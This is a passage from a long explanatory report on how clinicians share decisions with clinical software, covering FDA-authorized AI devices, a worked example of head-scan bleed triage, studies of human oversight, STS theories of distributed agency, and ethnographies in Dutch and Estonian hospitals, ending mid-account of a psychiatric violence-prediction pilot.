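# Shared decisions by clinicians and software: how practice adapts and who answers for errors

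## Decision software in the clinic and how its use is studied

Clinical decision software takes data about a patient and returns information a clinician can use to decide what to do, such as a warning, a probability, a mark on an image or a paragraph of advice. Hospitals have had such programs for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps a list of authorized devices that use artificial intelligence (AI). The first entry dates from 1995, and by June 2026 the list had about 1,450 entries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

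Much of the research on decision software concerns its accuracy. Sociologists and scholars of science and technology studies (STS), a field that examines how people make and use scientific knowledge and technical devices, have been more interested in what happens to clinical work once clinicians start using the software. Some of them hold that the capacity to act then lies in an arrangement of people and things, an idea known as distributed agency. This complicates the question of who must answer for a mistake. How far that is true depends a good deal on what the program does and when the clinician sees its output.

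### Four kinds of program

The simplest kind is the rule-based alert. Someone writes a condition in advance, and a warning appears whenever a patient's record meets it. For example, if a physician orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, a warning appears before the order goes through. The program has not learned from data, and anyone can look up the rule to see why the warning appeared.

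A risk score condenses many measurements into one number. A hospital might combine pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate the chance that a patient on the ward will deteriorate within hours. Developers usually fit the weights to past patients' records rather than setting them by hand, but someone still has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes emergency department scores as often locally developed and unregulated.

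Image classifiers assign a picture to a category, such as "suspected stroke" or "no suspected stroke". Developers build them by training a neural network on images that experts have labeled. One stroke program, which the FDA cleared in March (FDA, 2026), was trained on more than 200,000 brain scans labeled by radiologists.

Language-model assistants answer typed questions in prose. According to *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), OpenEvidence, a service for doctors, draws on sources including the full text of the JAMA medical journals, and the company estimates that 40% of US doctors use it daily. Unlike the other kinds of decision software, these assistants give output that depends on the clinician's wording and can change after a follow-up question. The Congressional Research Service found no sign, as of June 2026, that the FDA had authorized any device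 built on generative AI, though doctors already use such tools. US law exempts some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, on conditions that include letting the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation. Toro-Tobon describes the generative AI in primary care as often general-purpose and unregulated.

### How many clinicians use them

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for US doctors, surveys physicians on AI. Of the nearly 1,700 physicians who responded in 2026, 81% reported using it professionally, up from 38% in 2023, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*.

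That headline number includes many uses that are not clinical decisions. In O'Reilly's breakdown, 39% of physicians used AI to summarize research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 18% for translation. Only 17% used it to assist diagnosis. That figure is a better guide than four in five to how many physicians share decisions with software about what is wrong with a patient, though a research summary that a doctor reads before prescribing can also shape a decision. The survey leaves out nurses, and it may also miss some use by doctors who don't think of a risk score running in the background on their ward as AI.

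Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 FDA authorizations of such devices up to the end of 2025, including 331 in that year. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of those from 2023 to 2025, so the regulated software is concentrated in the reading of medical images. Lee and Youn warn that authorization does not show adoption, because a cleared product may have many hospital customers or none.

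### A head scan in the queue

When a patient comes in at night after falling and hitting his head, the emergency department may order a computed tomography (CT) scan to check for bleeding inside the skull. The scan joins the others on the radiologist's worklist. Bleeding of this kind kills up to 40% of patients within a month, and the pool of blood grows mostly in the first 6 to 24 hours, according to the background figures in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective multicenter study. Reading the scan takes about 8 minutes if it is clean and 13 to 14 if there is a bleed, but the average time from ordering an emergency scan to the final report is 5.9 hours, and much of the danger comes from that wait.

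Several companies sell software to shorten the wait. One product is Scaida BrainCT-ICH, which the FDA cleared in November 2025 (FDA 2025). It receives images from the worklist application and indicates only whether bleeding is suspected, not where the bleed is or which of five types it belongs to. It has no screen of its own and does not remove scans from the queue. The radiologist is still responsible for viewing the full images.

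The manufacturer tested it on 294 past scans from three US institutions, using three neuroradiologists' readings as the correct answers. It flagged 86.7% of real bleeds (its sensitivity) and left 88.7% of bleed-free scans unflagged (its specificity). The company ran no clinical tests. Its route to market required it to show that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and FDA accepted the comparison without any measurement of what radiologists do with the flags.

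What would a radiologist actually experience? Almost 64% of the test scans contained a bleed, which is far more than a hospital sees. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, a study of a program for the same task, 98 of 682 trauma patients had one, or 14.4%. The chance that a flag is correct depends on this prevalence:

P(bleed | flag) = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

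If Scaida's test results carry over to a population like that one, 144 of every 1,000 scans will show a bleed, and the program will flag 125 of them and miss 19. It will also flag 97 of the 856 scans without a bleed, so 56% of its flags will be correct. Among patients with minor trauma, where under 10% had a bleed, about 45% of flags will be correct. An unflagged scan will be clean about 40 times out of 41. A radiologist who works with this program for a few months will therefore see many false alarms but will very rarely find a bleed on an unflagged scan.

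### Where the software enters the work

The program in this example does triage, so it affects which scan the radiologist opens first. Software can also assist at other points. An order in the Federal Register (2020) treats software that marks suspicious regions on an image, software that scores the risk of disease and software that reorders the worklist as separate types of device, with separate rules. Timing can differ even within one type. For software that marks images, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) distinguishes a second reader, which shows its marks only after the radiologist has interpreted the scan unaided, from a concurrent reader, which makes them available throughout. In another arrangement, common with risk scores, the output is on the screen before the clinician has looked at anything.

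Using the software as a second reader lets the radiologist form an independent first impression, but it adds a step to every case. Showing the software's marks concurrently can save that step, but the radiologist then doesn't get an unaided first look.

Triage software seems to interfere least. The federal rule that governs it, which FindLaw reproduces, describes software that neither points to a location in the image nor removes cases from the queue. Triage can make detection much faster. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a deployment in which the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. But when flagged scans move up the queue, the rest move back. The maker of the stroke program that FDA cleared in 2026 stresses that it never lowers a scan's priority, but a patient whose scan keeps the same priority label can still wait longer. In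 the worked example above, the 19 missed bleeds could end up behind 97 flagged scans with nothing wrong. Although triage software formally only sorts the list, it also gives the radiologist an opinion about the diagnosis, because she can usually see that the program has flagged a possible bleed before she opens the scan.

### Programs that stay fixed and programs that change

Training sets a program's parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. If the manufacturer fixes them before approval, the same scan should get the same answer in January and in June. Other programs change when the manufacturer releases an updated version or someone retrains them on newer cases.

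US device regulation developed around products that don't change. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and a manufacturer that wants to alter it must generally file again. Since 2022 the law has allowed an exception, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer sets out in advance what it will modify and how it will assess the result. It can then make those changes without a new submission. A program that adjusts itself after each patient would go well beyond such planned changes.

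Even a program that stays the same can perform differently from one year to the next, because the conditions in which it is used change. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) point out in *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine* that approval does not guarantee good results on a particular hospital's patients, and that the performance of a static system can decline over time. Software outside FDA review is even less stable. A hospital can rewrite its own alert rules, and the vendor of a language-model assistant can replace the underlying model without any clinician asking for it. So a study of a named product may describe a version that nobody uses anymore.

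### The human in the loop

Nearly all of these arrangements rely on a human in the loop, a person who is meant to check the software's output before it takes effect. The check is partly for safety, since a qualified person can catch errors and weigh the output against what else is known about the patient. According to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, it also keeps responsibility for the final interpretation with the radiologist. European law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the compliance guide *The EU AI Act* advises that hospitals must name qualified staff to supervise each one, with the authority and the technical means to switch it off.

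Toro-Tobon calls the assumption behind all this fragile because it requires clinicians who are already short of time to reliably detect the errors of complex systems while caring for patients. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Forty-eight participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI program. The researchers told them that the program had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in stages, from 90% in the first ten trials to 60%, then 50%, then zero. Half of the participants had to commit to their own answer before seeing the advice.

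Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the program had deteriorated, and only 37.5% reported it when asked directly. Committing to an answer before seeing the program's advice did not help. The unaided answers of participants who did this stayed about as accurate throughout, so on balance they abandoned correct answers for wrong advice.

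The exact numbers should be treated with caution because over a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and they worked through headphones with no patient present. Still, most participants did not catch a program that was wrong every time, which should be easier to catch than one that is wrong occasionally. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, by contrast, junior radiologists and the software together detected bleeds better than either did alone. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for success: that the person and the program together do better than the program alone, or that they do no worse than the person alone. The failing heart-sound program caused participants to fall short of the second standard.

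### Watching the work

Experiments like this one measure outcomes under conditions that the researcher controls. Sociologists and STS scholars more often use ethnography, in which a researcher typically spends months in a workplace, watching people, talking with them and writing detailed field notes. In the case of the head scan, an ethnographer would sit in the reading room through the night. She would note whether the radiologist opens flagged scans immediately or first finishes what he is doing, what he says when a flag turns out to be false, and whether a colleague phones from the emergency department before the software has produced a result. She would also compare the department's written policy with what staff do during the night.

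Interviews are a related but weaker way to study how clinicians use software. Ganesh and colleagues interviewed 22 people in the US and the UK, most of them practitioners, about AI in radiology. Such interviews are a good way to learn how people understand their duties, but they cannot establish what people do when busy, because people may not remember it or may prefer not to mention it.

In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients or clinicians get the software, so a difference in results can be attributed to the software rather than to the kind of hospital that buys it. Much of the evidence on imaging software comes from a cheaper design, the reader study, in which radiologists interpret a set of old scans with and without the program. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers do not remember the cases. It also cautions that clinical conditions are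 hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and that adding extra diseased cases to the set, a common practice, will probably change how readers perform.

Ethnographers observe clinical work as it happens, interruptions included, and can find behavior that nobody had thought to measure. But ethnography cannot show how common that behavior is across hospitals or whether patients do better as a result. The hospitals that admit an observer may be unusual, people may act differently while being watched, and another observer might have written different notes. Even so, a few cases can show that something happens. If a department maintains that its radiologists always form their own view before looking at the software's flag, one well-documented case of a radiologist checking the flag first is enough to refute it. And where a trial finds that bleeds are detected sooner with the software, field notes can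 help explain whether this is because the queue changed or because radiologists looked harder at flagged scans.

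## What it means to say that clinician and software decide together

In *Redefining intelligence*, Van Voorst (2025) quotes a cardiologist on working with a program that marks high-risk patients in red: "we negotiate, me and my digital colleague here". A literal negotiation needs two parties who want something and can give way. The cardiologist may have meant much less, for instance that the red marks sometimes change which patients get a phone call that morning. Scholars who write that clinician and software decide together also differ in how much they claim.

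### Four things that can be distributed

Distributed agency is ambiguous because the "capacity to act" that it spreads across people and things has at least four meanings. The program that flags possible bleeds on emergency head scans shares in that capacity in some of these senses but not others.

| What is distributed | What having a share requires | The triage program's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
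| Causal influence | The outcome would have been different without it | The radiologist opens the scan sooner |
| Information processing | It turns some of the data into a result that the next step uses | It turns a set of images into a flag |
| Intention | It has an aim and acts for the sake of that aim | None that is easy to defend; the manufacturer and the hospital have the aim of finding bleeds early |
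| Authority | It has the right to settle the matter for others | None; the scan waits for the radiologist's report |

A person or program can influence a decision, process information about the patient, or have authority over care without doing all three. An electronic order form that fills in a standard dose influences what doctors prescribe, although it computes nothing about the patient. A risk score may process a great deal of data but have no effect because nobody opens the alert. A head of department who approves a treatment protocol has authority over the care of patients whose records she will never see. So evidence that a program changed a decision is fairly easy to get, but it does not show that the program intended the change or had the authority to make it.

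Intention is the hardest of the four to assign. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, discuss Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio's proposed distinction between causal, intentional and triadic agency. In triadic agency, a user, a designer and an artifact together bring something about. Johnson and Verdicchio attribute intention only to humans because "AI is computational whereas intentions are not". Kropp and Renner, who argue for a co-agency of people and machines, object that people often behave automatically too. Their example is a boy whose hand-washing began as a sensible precaution during the COVID-19 pandemic and became a compulsion.

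The example shows that people sometimes act without intending to, but not that a stroke classifier ever intends anything. Language-model assistants are a harder case because they can state a goal, give reasons for a recommendation and revise it when challenged. Philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to having intentions.

### Actor-network theory

The broadest claim comes from actor-network theory, which Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed from the 1980s to study science and technology. It starts from the idea that "the social" consists of machines, documents, buildings and money as well as people. In *After the individual in society*, Callon and Law (1997) illustrate this with Andrew, who directs a large British laboratory. Andrew negotiates with members of his laboratory, trades information with contacts in London and flies to Brussels to visit the European directorates.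 People who know him see him as a man of action.

Callon and Law then imagine taking things away from Andrew, including his telephone and fax machine, his secretary, the reports that reach his desk and the planes to Brussels. They also imagine his staff treating him as a porter. They conclude that he would no longer be a strategist, so his capacity for strategy was "an effect of a more or less stable arrangement of materials" and never his alone. They call such an arrangement of people and things a *hybrid collectif*.

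With his equipment back, Andrew can see from a table of staff hours that too few people are working on the laboratory's most important project. The figures exist because scientists fill in forms and administrators check and code them. Without that system, he could not step in before the project falls behind. A ward doctor who acts on a deterioration score is in a similar position, relying on the nurses who measured the pulse and blood pressure and on whoever chose the level that triggers an alarm.

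But the thought experiment establishes less than Callon and Law take from it. Something can be necessary for a decision without having a part in making it. Andrew would also stop planning without oxygen, but oxygen doesn't help decide the laboratory's strategy. Callon and Law also don't test the reverse case. If they had removed Andrew and left the fax machine, the laboratory would have needed another person to replace him, not a second fax machine. They acknowledge that one can treat Andrew as the one who acts and everything else as support, and they consider this misleading, but they don't show that it is false.

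Another of their examples shows the difference between influence and intention. Callon and Law retell Langdon Winner's story of Robert Moses, the New York planner who supposedly built low bridges over a parkway so that buses, and with them poor and Black residents, could not reach a beach. Later scholars have disputed the facts. If the story is true, the bridges kept excluding people after Moses had gone, but the intention to exclude them was his.

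Callon and Law also explain why one person usually gets the credit for what a network does. When a network holds together, one member comes to represent all of it, as Louis Pasteur represented his laboratories, his bacteria and the vaccinated sheep that survived anthrax. A radiologist's signature on a report likewise represents the scanner, the technologist who positioned the patient and the program that moved the scan up the queue.

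Latour also distinguishes intermediaries from mediators. As Kropp and Renner quote him, an intermediary passes something on unchanged, so "defining its input is enough to define its output", while mediators "transform, translate, distort, and modify" what they carry. In a hospital, the cable that brings a scan to the reading room is an intermediary. The triage program is a mediator, because it reduces a set of images to one mark, and the threshold someone chose affects which scans get the mark. Kropp and Renner think algorithms almost always mediate.

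The distinction between intermediaries and mediators depends on what something does on a given occasion, so it can apply to people too. A radiologist who signs whatever the program indicates has become an intermediary, and anyone who knew what the program had flagged could predict her report. A human in the loop is a check on the software only while she acts as a mediator, whose decisions can't be predicted from the software's output alone.

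Actor-network theory is most convincing about causal influence. Callon and Law extend it to intention and authority, because when Andrew loses his equipment, he also loses his plans and his standing with his staff. This shows that his intentions and authority depend on the arrangement, but not that the fax machine has a share in them.

### Distributed cognition and cognitive assemblages

The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how teams on US Navy ships worked out their position by hand when they were near land. Sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported the bearings by telephone. Another sailor wrote the bearings in a log, and a plotter drew them on a chart as lines that crossed at the ship's position.

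No member of the team did the whole calculation, and part of it took place in the instruments and on the chart. Hutchins therefore treated the team and its equipment as one cognitive system and traced how information passed from one medium to the next. In his theory, distributed cognition, information processing is spread across people and equipment. The theory does not require the chart to understand anything, and it does not change the captain's authority.

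An observer can trace a head scan in the same way. It begins as X-ray measurements and becomes in turn a stack of images, a flag, a position on a list, a sentence in a report and a telephone call to the emergency department. At each step, the observer can ask what information was kept and what was lost. For example, the flag from a triage program doesn't give the location of the bleed, so the radiologist has to find it in the images.

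N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, goes further with her idea of cognitive assemblages. According to van Voorst, these are collectives of humans, nonhumans and computational media, and Hayles distributes cognition, agency and intentionality among all of them. Her example is reading an e-book, in which information and interpretations circulate between a human reader and a machine reader. She replaces the human/nonhuman division with one between cognizers, which include people, other living things and many technical systems, and noncognizers, such as inanimate objects. An image classifier would presumably be a cognizer and a lead apron would not, whereas actor-network theorists could treat both as actors.

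That distinction seems more useful for describing a radiology department than a definition that includes everything. But Hayles also describes technical systems as making choices and decisions, and it is easy to confuse different senses of those words. A classifier "chooses" when it outputs one label instead of the other, whereas a surgeon who chooses not to operate has weighed what the patient stands to lose and may have to defend the choice to the family.

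Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2025) present one of the most extreme versions of this idea in *Beyond cyborgs*. They use "cybork", from "cyborg" and "work", for the work that people and machines do in a shared practice, which "can in no way be reduced to its component parts". They think people pick out separate bodies and devices within it mostly because human senses evolved to notice solid things.

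Researchers can study a radiologist and a program separately, because hospitals can switch programs off and reader studies compare the same radiologists with and without them. They can therefore test whether a clinician and software together produce something that neither would produce alone, which may well be the case. The claim that people and their tools are inseparable is defensible about humanity and technology in general, since hardly anyone has practiced medicine without tools, but it is much harder to accept about one radiologist and one program.

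### A test for a joint decision

This suggests a counterfactual test: would either party alone have decided otherwise? Let *c* be what the clinician would have decided without the program, *s* what would have happened if someone had simply acted on the program's output, and *j* the decision they actually reached. "Either" then has two readings:

- Loose: *j* ≠ *c* or *j* ≠ *s*
- Strict: *j* ≠ *c* and *j* ≠ *s*

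The loose reading is too broad because it counts a decision as joint whenever clinician and program disagree, even if a radiologist glanced at an incorrect flag and dismissed it. The strict reading requires each of them to have made a difference to the decision. Although it gives odd results in some cases, it is closer to what people mean when they say that neither made the decision alone.

Kropp and Renner class a blood pressure monitor as a passive device that a person can switch off. A doctor who raises a patient's dose after a reading of 170 over 100 would not have done so without the reading, so *j* ≠ *c*. But there is no *s*, because the monitor gives a number and proposes no dose. That seems right, since the monitor supplies evidence and does not answer the question the doctor is deciding. Besides, if this monitor had been missing, the doctor would have fetched another and probably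 made the same decision.

A pacemaker intervenes without anyone's help when the heart's own rhythm fails. A cardiologist programmed it, perhaps months earlier, and different settings would have produced different pulses. The cardiologist and the device both affected the outcome, but no clinician was there to make a decision when the pulse came. This is better described as delegation than as deciding together, because the cardiologist chose a rule and the device applies it.

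Suppose a surgeon wants to operate tonight and asks a colleague for a second opinion. The colleague would send the patient home. They talk and agree to repeat the scan in the morning. The joint decision (*j*) differs from both the surgeon's original choice (*c*) and the colleague's (*s*), so the case easily passes the strict test.

An image classifier that answers yes or no will almost never pass the strict test on a single scan. If the radiologist and the program disagree, her report will match one of their answers. If they agree, she will almost always report what both concluded. So in one of the most common uses of clinical software, hardly any decisions count as joint under that test.

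Over a series of scans, a radiologist working with a program can produce a set of reports that neither would have produced alone, even though each report matches the answer one of them would have given. Suppose their answers differ on 12 of 100 scans, and the radiologist adopts the program's answer on five of these and keeps her own on seven. If she also keeps the shared answer on the other 88, her final reports differ from her unaided ones on five scans and from the program's answers on seven.

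**A language-model assistant** can pass the test on a single case, as the colleague did. A doctor might ask which antibiotic to use, receive a suggestion, mention that the patient's kidneys are failing, receive a different suggestion and settle on a third option that the exchange brought to mind. But *s*, what the program alone would have decided, is hard to determine here. The program has no answer until someone asks, the answer depends on the wording, and the same question asked twice may get two different replies, so *s* is a range of possible answers.

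It can be hard to know what a clinician would have concluded without the software's advice. In *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025) refer to human-first protocols, in which the clinician makes a judgment before seeing the advice, and AI-first protocols, in which the advice comes first. Only a human-first protocol records the clinician's independent judgment. Schlicker and colleagues had such a record in their heart-sound experiment, so they could trace wrong final answers to the program's advice.

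When radiologists see the software's output from the start, a randomized trial can show how often the software changes decisions on average, but not whether a particular radiologist would have read a particular scan differently without it. After a patient is harmed, people want to know about that particular scan.

The test also misses some of the software's influence. If the radiologist would have found the bleed anyway, the flag did not change what she reported. But it may have made her more confident or less thorough, and it may have brought the patient to surgery hours earlier.

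The colleague's case is the most awkward result for anyone who defends the idea of a joint decision.

Ordinary advice also passes the strict test, so the test is not specific to software. A specialist's letter or a guideline read at the right moment might pass too. A stricter definition could also require each party's contribution to respond to the other's. That would exclude the monitor, the pacemaker and a classifier whose output stays the same whatever the radiologist thinks of it. It would still include both the language-model assistant and the colleague, so it would not be specific to software either.

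Callon and Law would accept this, because they think action is collective in any case. But in medicine, a doctor who takes advice is already understood to weigh it and make the decision herself. A program that passes the test has influenced a decision about as much as good or bad advice does. That influence can be great, but describing it does not require a new kind of decision-maker.

### The quarrel over symmetry

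Whether a program belongs in the same category as a human colleague is an old dispute in science and technology studies (STS). It began with Callon's (1986) *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, a study of a controversy over the decline of scallops in St Brieuc Bay, France. Callon committed himself to explaining conflicting viewpoints in the same terms, which he called "generalised symmetry", and to giving up any prior distinction between the natural and the social. He treated the scallops as actors alongside the researchers and the fishermen.

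In *Epistemological chicken*, the sociologists Collins and Yearley (1992) attacked this paper together with one by Latour on mechanical door closers. They argued that both papers brought back naturalism, which explains what scientists believe by what nature is like, and technical determinism, which explains what people do by what their machines are like. Sociologists of science had worked hard to avoid both kinds of explanation. They tried to explain how scientists come to agree without assuming which side is right about nature.

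A sociologist who writes that the scallops refused to attach themselves to the collectors has to rely on marine biologists to know what the scallops did, so she ends up repeating the findings she meant to examine. The same thing can happen in a radiology reading room. An observer who notes that "the program detected the bleed" is relying on someone else's judgment, most likely a radiologist's, that there was a bleed.

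Callon and Latour (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, replied that their research program was the only way out of this quandary. They argued that Collins and Yearley still took nature and society as given and used one to explain the other, whereas actor-network theorists want to explain how people come to draw the line between the two. Callon and Law later made the same point more gently. They accept a distinction between humans and nonhumans, but only as an outcome, and cite disputes over embryos and life support as evidence that the boundary is often unsettled in practice.

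The reply answers the charge of determinism better than it answers the practical objection. Someone still has to establish what the program contributed, and symmetry is not a method for doing so. The reader studies and trials that can measure this contribution come from medicine and engineering. Symmetry is a good rule for taking notes, because an observer who follows it records what the flag changed as carefully as what the radiologist said. It does not show that the program and the radiologist have the same abilities. The editors who introduce an essay by Latour read the theory in this modest way. They explain that machines do not think or decide as people do, but that their behavior often has a comparable role because the material world limits what people can do. For example, nobody can simply tell a car engine to get 100 miles per gallon.

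Another objection concerns motives. Taylor (2005) notes that Latour and Callon use one label, "actant", for humans, other living beings and objects, and calls for more attention to the psychology of agents. A radiologist may report a doubtful shadow because she is tired or because she missed one last month, while a program may flag the same shadow because its score was just above a threshold. Calling both actants hides this difference, which anyone trying to prevent another false alarm would need to know about.

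Collins has stayed on the asymmetrical side, though in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) credits language models with startling improvements in handling language and with the potential to keep up with changing human knowledge. He also finds that they have "no moral compass", since they give fabrications as fluently as facts. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) compare how these models gather data with how humans build knowledge. The fluency Collins describes matters in consultations because a doctor can often hear that a colleague is guessing, but she loses that cue if a program's prose sounds equally sure either way.

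### Where people and machines still differ

In *Agencies in Technology Design*, the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman accepts much of actor-network theory, including the idea that people's capacities for action come from their relations with other people and things. But she insists that humans and artifacts differ. She thinks the usual formula, that the two are "mutually constituted", needs a closer look because it reveals little about how they differ or whose work gets noticed.

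Suchman treats the capacity for action as distributed across people, machines and routines, which all contribute but in very different ways. One of her examples is Dawn Goodwin's study of anesthesia. As the patient goes under, the work of sustaining vital functions passes step by step from the patient's body to an arrangement of staff, machines and routines, and later it passes back. A ventilator moves air, while the anesthetist has to interpret ambiguous signs and justify acting on them. In keyhole surgery, which Margun Aanestad studied, nurses became more central to keeping the arrangement working even as they became less visible to others. A description of surgeon and machine acting as one would leave the nurses out.

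Suchman's best-known evidence comes from her study of a photocopier. She came to Xerox's Palo Alto research center as a doctoral student in 1979 and became interested in a newly launched machine that customers found too complicated. Her colleagues set out to build an "intelligent, interactive" help system for it, and she analyzed recordings of people trying to follow the instructions. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, she reports that the machine had access only to user actions that changed its own state. It could detect a pressed button but not a puzzled look or a remark to someone alongside. She describes "radical asymmetries" in the access that user and machine have to what is going on, and argues that these severely limit their ability to interact in the way people do with each other.

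Much of this applies to the head scan. The triage program receives the images, but not the paramedic's remark that the patient takes blood thinners, or any sign that the radiologist doubts the flag. The radiologist usually cannot see why the program flagged the scan. The asymmetry is smaller with a language-model assistant that has access to the patient's record, because it has far more information than the photocopier did and a clinician can correct it in plain words. But the assistant still depends on what someone has typed, recorded or connected it to.

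Suchman does not treat the differences as fixed. She borrows a question from the scholar Sara Ahmed, "which differences matter, here?", and wants researchers to answer it case by case. Wilson and colleagues, who draw on her work, leave the question less open. They use the term human-machine "combination" and avoid words such as "partner" and "teammate", so that agency, intent and accountability can remain "unproblematically and exclusively human".

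People hold the authority over clinical software, but much of it can lie with people other than the clinician who uses it. Kropp and Renner, who otherwise stress how entangled people and machines are, point out that certain actors authorize the introduction of AI and that "none of those actors is AI itself". But a radiologist who works with a triage program may have had no say in buying it and may not know who chose its threshold, and the people who made those decisions may never see the scans.

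## What researchers saw in hospitals

Few researchers have spent long periods watching clinicians work with AI. Those who have describe very different reactions, from doctors who disputed the software's output to laboratory staff who could not imagine the program being wrong.

Van Voorst, who recorded the cardiologist's remark about a "digital colleague", is an anthropologist at the University of Amsterdam. She interviewed medical staff at two Dutch and two Estonian hospitals and spent time in their offices, canteens and staff rooms. She found many interviewees by asking earlier ones for recommendations, so they may have been unusually interested in AI.

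### A skin clinic and a laboratory

At a Dutch hospital, a dermatologist showed van Voorst a program that estimates the risk of skin cancer from a photograph of a mole. Its developers had praised its clear guidance, so she asked him what percentage would lead him to remove a mole. He had no threshold. If the number was extremely high, he told her, "that is when my work truly begins", because he then had to find out whether the alarm was valid.

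The dermatologist had reason to be suspicious of the program, which in pilot studies had rarely missed a skin cancer but had often raised false alarms. The dermatologists knew this, but they could not explain how they chose which alarms to doubt. "You just know," said a doctor who had graduated a little over three years earlier. When the dermatologist brought up a mole with an alarming score, he shook his head, zoomed in on the photo and said he wanted to see the patient in person before doing anything.

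Van Voorst attributes this to intuition, but the clinicians may have been following a sensible rule they couldn't state. A high score from a program known for false alarms is a good reason to look again when the picture doesn't look like cancer. Unstated rules can also be bad, and van Voorst's observations cannot show whether this one was sensible because she did not track what the patients turned out to have.

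In Estonia, a researcher visited a laboratory where a program searched blood samples for patterns, such as a link between high levels of a substance and a rare disease. Staff told her that AI should never work autonomously and that their role was to oversee it. In practice, they treated its results as facts on which to base a grant application or an article. The head of the department told her that only humans make mistakes. Another employee was surprised by the suggestion that someone should oversee the program, because "I have no idea what this AI exactly does!"

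Staff seem to have had no way to check the program. No human had done its task before, the data sets were too big to search by hand, and nobody van Voorst met knew how the program reached its results. Staff also seemed unaware of where it came from. A doctoral student had built it with funding from a pharmaceutical company, which wanted to detect diseases that it was already treating or developing treatments for. The company's aim would affect which diseases the laboratory could find, though it would not make any particular result false.

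The evidence from Estonia is thinner than that from the dermatologists. Van Voorst attended only one short meeting at which staff discussed the program's output, and otherwise relied on interviews, coffee breaks and birthday parties, so someone may have validated the results elsewhere. She concedes that the comparison is unfair because the laboratory staff rarely saw individual patients. The consequences of an error also differ. A false alarm about a mole can lead to an unnecessary operation, but other researchers may still catch a false pattern in blood data before it affects anyone's care.

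### From tinkering to collaborative tinkering

Van Voorst calls what the dermatologists do "collaborative tinkering". The older term, "tinkering", comes from Annemarie Mol, Jeannette Pols and other scholars of care, who use it to describe how carers keep trying things until something works for a particular patient, even if the manual recommends something else.

Pols (2010), in *The Heart of the Matter. About Good Nursing and Telecare*, studied Dutch nurses who monitored chronically ill patients remotely. Many nurses had worried that this would lead them to neglect patients. According to van Voorst, Pols found that contact became more frequent and more specialized. On a home visit, a nurse might notice that the dishes had been standing for six days or that the patient smelled unwashed. Nurses missed such things over a webcam, and compensated by going through more data, considering whether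 the data seemed reliable, and contacting patients more readily when something worried them.

Pols called this new sensitivity a "mechanical sixth sense". She did not define it precisely, but van Voorst suggests it means extra alertness in nurses who fear the technology will make them miss something. The dermatologist who wants to see the patient in person behaves in much the same way.

The nurses in Pols's study were adjusting to devices. Van Voorst adds that the program adjusts too, because clinicians' feedback helps to optimize it. She therefore describes doctor and program as tinkering together as one "hybrid" unit. The program's adjustment makes the tinkering collaborative, but it is the part of her account with the least evidence.

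### Scores that nobody used

Nurses on acute psychiatric wards have to judge many times a day whether a patient is about to become violent. Being too cautious can do harm, because preventing an attack can mean forcibly injecting patients or locking them in an isolation cell. *Doubt or punish* (Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues, 2024) followed a three-month pilot of a program for predicting violence at two clinics of a Dutch psychiatric hospital. Carboni spent 50 hours there, attending the daily handovers and sitting with nurses at their stations, as she describes in her doctoral thesis, *Broken glass in the clinic* (2024).

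The nurses judged behavior against what was normal for each patient. A raised voice could be a warning sign in one patient and a symptom of low blood sugar in another, who perhaps needed only a snack. Carboni watched a woman in an isolation cell fling a cup to the floor, spilling water on a nurse's foot. The psychiatrist still thought she seemed much calmer, and the staff discussed moving her back to the ward the next day.

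The hospital already turned such judgments into numbers with the Brøset Violence Checklist, which gives one point for each of six behaviors, such as irritability or verbal threats, if the behavior is unusual for that patient. At three points or more, staff are supposed to prepare for an attack. Nurses complained that they filled in the checklist at the end of a shift, by which time they had usually dealt with the problem. They also sometimes changed the result. One patient who had kicked a door and thrown an ashtray scored six, which under the protocol meant isolation. The nurses considered his behavior rebellion rather than aggression, so they gave him medication and went back and changed the score.

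Management wanted to replace the checklist with a program that looked for predictive words in the nurses' own notes. The hospital's data scientist adapted it from an existing model, and she told Carboni that management had chosen violence as the topic mostly because that model was available. To train the program, she needed to know when violence had occurred, so she used incident reports, which nurses were supposed to file but rarely did. Many notes in the training data therefore contained words like "hit" and "throwing" but had no recorded incident. The word "colleague" raised a patient's score, probably because nurses never approach an aggressive patient alone.

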